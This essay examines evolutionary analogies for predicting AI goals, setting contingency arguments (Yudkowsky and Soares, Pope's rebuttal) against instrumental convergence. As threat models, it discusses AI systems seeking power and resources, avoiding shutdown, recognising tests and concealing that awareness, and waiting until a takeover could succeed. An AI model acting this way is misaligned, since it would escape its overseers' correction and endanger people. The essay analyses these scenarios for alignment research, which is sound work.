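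Small models can stand in for large ones in some respects. In the PolyPythias, measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed almost the same course at every size, with average correlations of 0.94 or more. But small models are a poor guide to rare failures, since both unusual runs occurred at the largest size and none at the four smaller ones. Even at the largest size, someone who trained only three of the ten seeds would have had a 47 per cent chance of missing both failures.

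A single run can also mislead researchers about a training method. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested whether models learn better if they first train on an artificial language of nested brackets. Across three seeds, the method consistently raised the average score, by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one seed could have concluded that the method harms grammar or that it helps. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that, with smaller models in several languages, the same method made some runs learn more efficiently and others less.

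## Arguments from evolution about the goals that training produces

Nobody can yet train a hundred copies of an AI system far more capable than people and compare their goals, so some people argue from evolution instead. One argument, based on contingency, is that a trained system's goals depend on accidents, so developers cannot predict them. The other, based on convergence, is that some behaviours, such as gathering power, are so widely useful that most training runs will produce them.

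### Desires that arose by accident

The best-known argument from contingency comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The part of their case that draws on evolution has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, but it gave them desires for other things, which led to reproduction only in ancestral conditions.
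2. Which desires arose depended on accidents.
3. Training is similar in the relevant way, because it selects for outward behaviour and leaves open what motives produce it.
4. Developers therefore cannot read a trained system's goals off its objective.

Soares illustrated the first step on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people could make fast food and Oreos, the same taste led them to eat badly. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way when systems gain new options. Natural selection could not simply have given people the aim of spreading their genes because, as Yudkowsky points out in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, no human understood natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

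Empathy is their main example of the second step. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early humans predicted friends and rivals by imagining being them, using their own brains as a model. The brain did not fully separate these imagined feelings from its own, so people came to wince when someone else dropped a rock on a toe. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead have evolved to value others strictly by relatedness and never come to care about strangers. Culture added more accidents to human values. They think the belief that all people are equal before God helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that every path of history would have led there.

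*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* calls its own account of empathy oversimplified, and that account is a guess about the past of one species. The paper still predicts that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it ran again from about the level of jellyfish. Experiments make this plausible for anatomy and genes, since lineages converge less when their common ancestor is more distant. No experiment has measured how often similar motives evolve.

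An AI system cannot take the same shortcut to empathy, because it does not start with a humanlike brain to use as a model of other people's. Gradient descent can also store much more information than evolution could. The three billion letters of the human genome hold about 750 megabytes, from which a whole brain has to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genuine friendliness was a compact way to make people who looked friendly, since the genome could not hold complete instructions for lying. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. Weights can store a vast number of friendly conversational patterns, so there is less need for training to produce a friendly character.

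Yudkowsky and Soares think the differences between gradient descent and natural selection make humanlike values less likely, so their argument does not require the two processes to be closely alike. A critic therefore has to show that some difference makes a system's goals easier to predict.

Even if all four steps are right, they are not enough to establish the book's conclusion that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". That conclusion needs further premises. One is that few possible goals would leave people alive if something very powerful pursued them. Another is that developers will miss some problems, partly because these may appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built a successor. The history of human desires provides little evidence for either premise.

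### Did evolution train human values?

Quintin Pope disputes the third step in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI abilities that alignment methods would not keep up with. Evolution adjusts genes, which set up a brain and its reward system. The brain then learns during its lifetime, and in most animals everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain, at two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

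David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this kind of two-level process in 1991. Each of their creatures had one network that chose its actions and another that evaluated whether its situation was good or bad. Genes fixed the evaluating network for life, but set only the starting weights of the acting network, which then learned from the evaluations. Creatures with a bad evaluating network became better at harmful behaviour, such as running towards predators. Evolution gradually improved the evaluating networks, whereas ordinary gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts.

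Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as two training runs of the same learning process on different data. Someone who grew up eating ice cream learned to like it from experience, so their taste for it is not off-distribution behaviour. It is weak evidence about what a single trained network will do when its circumstances change.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, agree that gradient descent is closer to human learning than to evolution, and they think this makes its results predictable. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of example by saying that culture shapes people as it does because of the particular brains they have. The child's opinion may be predictable given a human brain, but a network does not start with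 one.

Others question Pope's account of evolution. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. But he notes that some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. If that view is right, evolution shaped human desires more directly than Pope thinks.

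In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman objects to the comparison with human learning. Language models train on several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees, while people can learn a skill from a handful of examples. Models also have separate phases of training and use, which people don't. These differences are real, but they don't affect Pope's main point that gradient descent adjusts the network that acts.

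The best reply to Pope does not rely on evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that we cannot tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so we cannot confidently predict the network's behavior in new conditions. The hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT are a direct example, because they scored alike on familiar sentences but very differently on some unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence for the fourth step than the ice cream example, because it comes from gradient descent. It is also mildly encouraging, because the researchers exposed the difference with a test they had designed for that purpose.

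### Whether testing can close the gap

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks developers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can test a system in many environments, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They can also look inside it and train it not to want power. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar argument using dog breeding, since breeders controlled the conditions in which they selected dogs.

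Rob Bensinger, who defends the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that these tools exist but doubts that they will be enough. Bensinger uses evolution only to illustrate that the link between a training target and a mind's eventual goals is "complex and contingent by default". Bensinger argues that current models already have many conflicting drives, and that developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, a restriction may hold in English but fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

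Bensinger also compares a developer to a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, testing the general while he is too weak to stage a coup reveals little about how he will act once he could succeed. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long middle range of power in which an actor, such as Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If AI systems spend time in that range, developers can observe problems and correct them.

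Both sides are therefore predicting off-distribution behaviour. Developers could partly test these predictions by checking how often a correction that works on one model still works on a more capable successor. This would not reproduce the situation Bensinger fears most, in which a system could win, but frequent failures before then would be strong evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that everyday experience contradicts the book, because millions of people use AI systems and rarely if ever catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these systems until they acted friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what produces it. Barnett and colleagues object that, on the same grounds, one could doubt a colleague who brings in home-made cookies. The cases differ because we have long experience of other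 people, whose brains are like the colleague's. Millions of conversations with one model all come from the same set of weights, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### Are people misaligned with evolution?

Some critics reject the first step. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, most people want a future that contains many people like themselves, and our supposedly misaligned drives led to industry and a population explosion. A species that cared much more about reproduction might not have become more numerous than ours. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also counts humanity as a success by evolution's measure.

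*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* presents the opposing view and separates two claims. The modest claim is that people regularly trade reproductive success against other things they value, for example by using contraception. The more controversial claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a claim is about outcomes or motives. Humans have been extremely successful at reproducing, with a population of about eight billion, even though their motives differ from what selection favoured. A developer has reason to worry about a similar difference in a trained system even if it scores well, because a system with different motives may stop scoring well when it gains new options.

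Evolution may also have no target at all. A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepts that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy. That concession weakens the comparison somewhat, since a developer usually has an intended result and can notice when training misses it.

One defender of the optimistic view concedes that the outlook would be poor if a single system took over, because its concern for people might happen to be low. If many systems shared power, the defender argues, their differences would average out. This works only if their goals vary independently. If N systems each differ from what people want by an amount with variance σ², and any two of these amounts have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

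σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The variance falls to 1 per cent of σ² with 100 independent systems, but if the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it stays above 50 per cent however many systems there are. Systems that developers adapt from one base model share the chance effects of its early training, so their errors could be highly correlated.

### One history, seen by its own product

Both sides rely on a single case, human evolution. Hannun notes that nature is the only system known to have produced humanlike intelligence, which leaves "a sample size of one". This case shows that selection for reproduction can produce minds that want other things, but it cannot show how often this happens or how much those desires would vary if evolution were replayed.

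Other species provide a little more evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that lions routinely kill cubs fathered by others, so kindness is not a general result of evolution. But the argument is mainly about what happens to a mind's desires when it develops advanced technology, and no species other than humans has done that.

We also could not be studying this history if our ancestors had evolved desires that stopped them from reproducing. *Evolution Solved Alignment* acknowledges this selection effect, but argues that we have found no remains of other intelligent species, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or ancient relatives of elephants, as we should have if such species often failed in this way.

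That evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a species with humanlike intelligence has a probability q of dying out because of its desires, and that k other species on Earth reached that level long ago. The probability that none of them died out in this way is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If k is 10 and q is 0.5, this probability is about 0.1 per cent, so the lack of ruins would be strong evidence that failure is uncommon. But if k is zero, the probability is 1 whatever q is. As far as anyone knows, no other species has reached that level, so the lack of ruins is evidence of how rarely such intelligence evolves and almost no evidence about q. Our own survival doesn't help us estimate q either, because any species that asks the question must have survived so far. It may also be too early to judge, since modern contraception has existed for only a few generations.

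The same selection effect weakens the argument from contingency. The accidents behind human kindness seem especially important to us because we value the result. Observers in another replay of evolution could find a different series of accidents just as important, whether or not most replays led to something like kindness.

### What most paths might lead to

The argument from convergence begins with behaviours that are useful for many different goals. Acquiring money and computing power and avoiding being switched off would help a system do more of almost anything. Recognising when it is being tested may also help. If training favours systems that succeed at a wide range of tasks, it should favour these behaviours too, whatever the details of a particular run. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the behaviours are instruments for reaching other goals.

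Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes between convergent and contingent ruin in the history of AI as a whole. Suppose superintelligence is easy to align, but Greenpeace builds it first and aligns it to protect the environment, and it then wipes out humanity. That ruin would be contingent because it depends on who built superintelligence first. Ruin is convergent if nearly all paths lead to it. For example, a laboratory might fail to notice that a prototype is considering how to kill everyone. Closer monitoring would prevent that failure, but competing developers might then train away the visible signs of such thinking and carry on. Yudkowsky adds that convergent ruin is not inevitable, though avoiding it could require something as drastic as an international halt to large training runs.

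Claims about how often training produces power-seeking systems are separate from claims about how likely ruin is. Many training runs could produce power-seeking systems while governments kept them under control. Or ruin could be likely because developers compete, even if only a minority of runs went wrong.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, examine a version of the argument that depends more heavily on evolution. Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. In a summary for a general audience, Boudry and Friederich reply that intelligence alone does not determine goals. Humans and gorillas have such drives because they evolved by natural selection, and an AI with a different origin need not want to dominate anyone.

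This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligent things naturally want power, but it mostly doesn't address the argument from instrumental convergence, because a system could seek power purely as a means. The weaker premise in that argument is that training will favour seeking power in this way. Training reinforces power-seeking only if it raises the score in situations that occur in training, and a programming assistant can get the top score just by writing good code. The assistant might be able to work out that seizing more computers would help, yet never consider it because its training shaped how it approaches programming tasks. A comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the general point that capabilities depend on the particular environment, data and network design, and that training produces them if they increase reward.

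### Hopes that values converge

Some people see convergence as a reason to hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would share some human values. Yudkowsky and Soares collect several versions of this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*. Some expect the AI to care about suffering because it would understand it, or to value fairness because cheats get a bad reputation. Others expect it to love novelty because a mind that never explored would miss useful discoveries.

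Yudkowsky and Soares reply that different minds may need to do the same work without having the same feelings. Curiosity makes people investigate things that might turn out to be useful, but a system could simply estimate the value of finding out. Suppose that a sealed box has a 5 per cent chance of containing something worth 100 units and costs 2 units to open. The expected gain is

0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3

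A system that made this calculation would open the box without enjoying discovery. Similarly, the woodpecker and the aye-aye both extract grubs from wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and tongue while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

The same reasoning applies to power-seeking, but is less reassuring there. A system that gathers resources as a means to some other end can be as dangerous as one that enjoys power. The pessimistic argument therefore depends only on similar behaviour, while the hope that AI will care about people depends on similar values. Fair behaviour could be enough for a while if it benefited the system, but a system that was fair only to protect its reputation might stop once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Power-seeking could likewise stop if close monitoring removed its benefits.

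A more modest hope is that separately trained systems will learn similar concepts, such as human welfare, that developers could use to specify goals. Some evidence suggests that image classifiers share features, though mainly in their first layers. Even if concepts converge, a system may understand a value without sharing it. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a model can predict what drunk people will write without becoming drunk.

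### What is situational awareness contingent on?

A trait can arise repeatedly and still have a requirement, as with trees, which have evolved many times but only among vascular plants. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training or in use, may also have a requirement. An argument by Jan Kulveit suggests one possibility, that the system must learn from data its own actions produce. If so, a model that learned only from a fixed collection of text would be much less likely to develop situational awareness.

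Knowing what a trait requires could offer a better way to prevent it. To prevent trees, stopping vascular plants from becoming established would have been more reliable than cutting down every tall plant, because a single one that escaped might be enough to start a forest. Testing finished models for situational awareness is like looking for tall plants, but harder, because a model that has it might recognise the test and hide its awareness.

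Whether Kulveit's condition is necessary depends on what counts as situational awareness. If a model only has to behave differently when people test it, it might learn to do so from documents about how developers test AI. If it needs a picture of itself that stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions, learning from its own actions seems more important. This second, narrower definition may give the trait a requirement that is easier to remove, but it could also exclude simpler forms that are dangerous enough to matter.

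Removing the condition would also mean giving up the standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, because they meet it. Developers rely on these methods to train systems that carry out tasks. Giving them up would be like preventing all vascular plants, including nearly every crop, to avoid trees.

The question is still useful because researchers could investigate it by training matching models with and without data from their own actions, and with and without documents about AI testing, then comparing how well the models recognise tests. They would need to train each version with several random seeds, since a difference between just two models could be due to chance. Biologists did something similar when they removed the *gltA* mutation from an early citrate-eating bacterium.

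### Different goals, similar behaviour

One argument treats AI systems as unpredictable, and the other makes a prediction about them. They are compatible if the systems' goals vary but the behaviour that serves those goals does not. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* imagines one system that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes and another that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake. Both could use all the matter and energy they can get.

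Suppose that twelve training runs produced systems with twelve different goals, and that every system gathered resources. Developers could then predict this dangerous behaviour without being able to predict any system's final goal.

But accidents could also affect whether a system has far-reaching goals in the first place. It might instead acquire a collection of habits, each tied to a particular kind of task, and have little use for extra power. If only systems with far-reaching goals seek power, then

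P(seeks power) = P(far-reaching goals) × P(seeks power, given far-reaching goals)

Instrumental convergence is an argument that the last factor is high. If it is 0.9, the overall probability is 81 per cent when nine training runs in ten produce far-reaching goals, but 9 per cent when one in ten does. The argument from contingency gives no reason to expect either frequency, and someone who believes that training produces unpredictable goals should also be unsure how far-reaching those goals will be. Training on longer and more varied tasks may make far-reaching goals more common, and researchers could test this by comparing many runs of smaller models.
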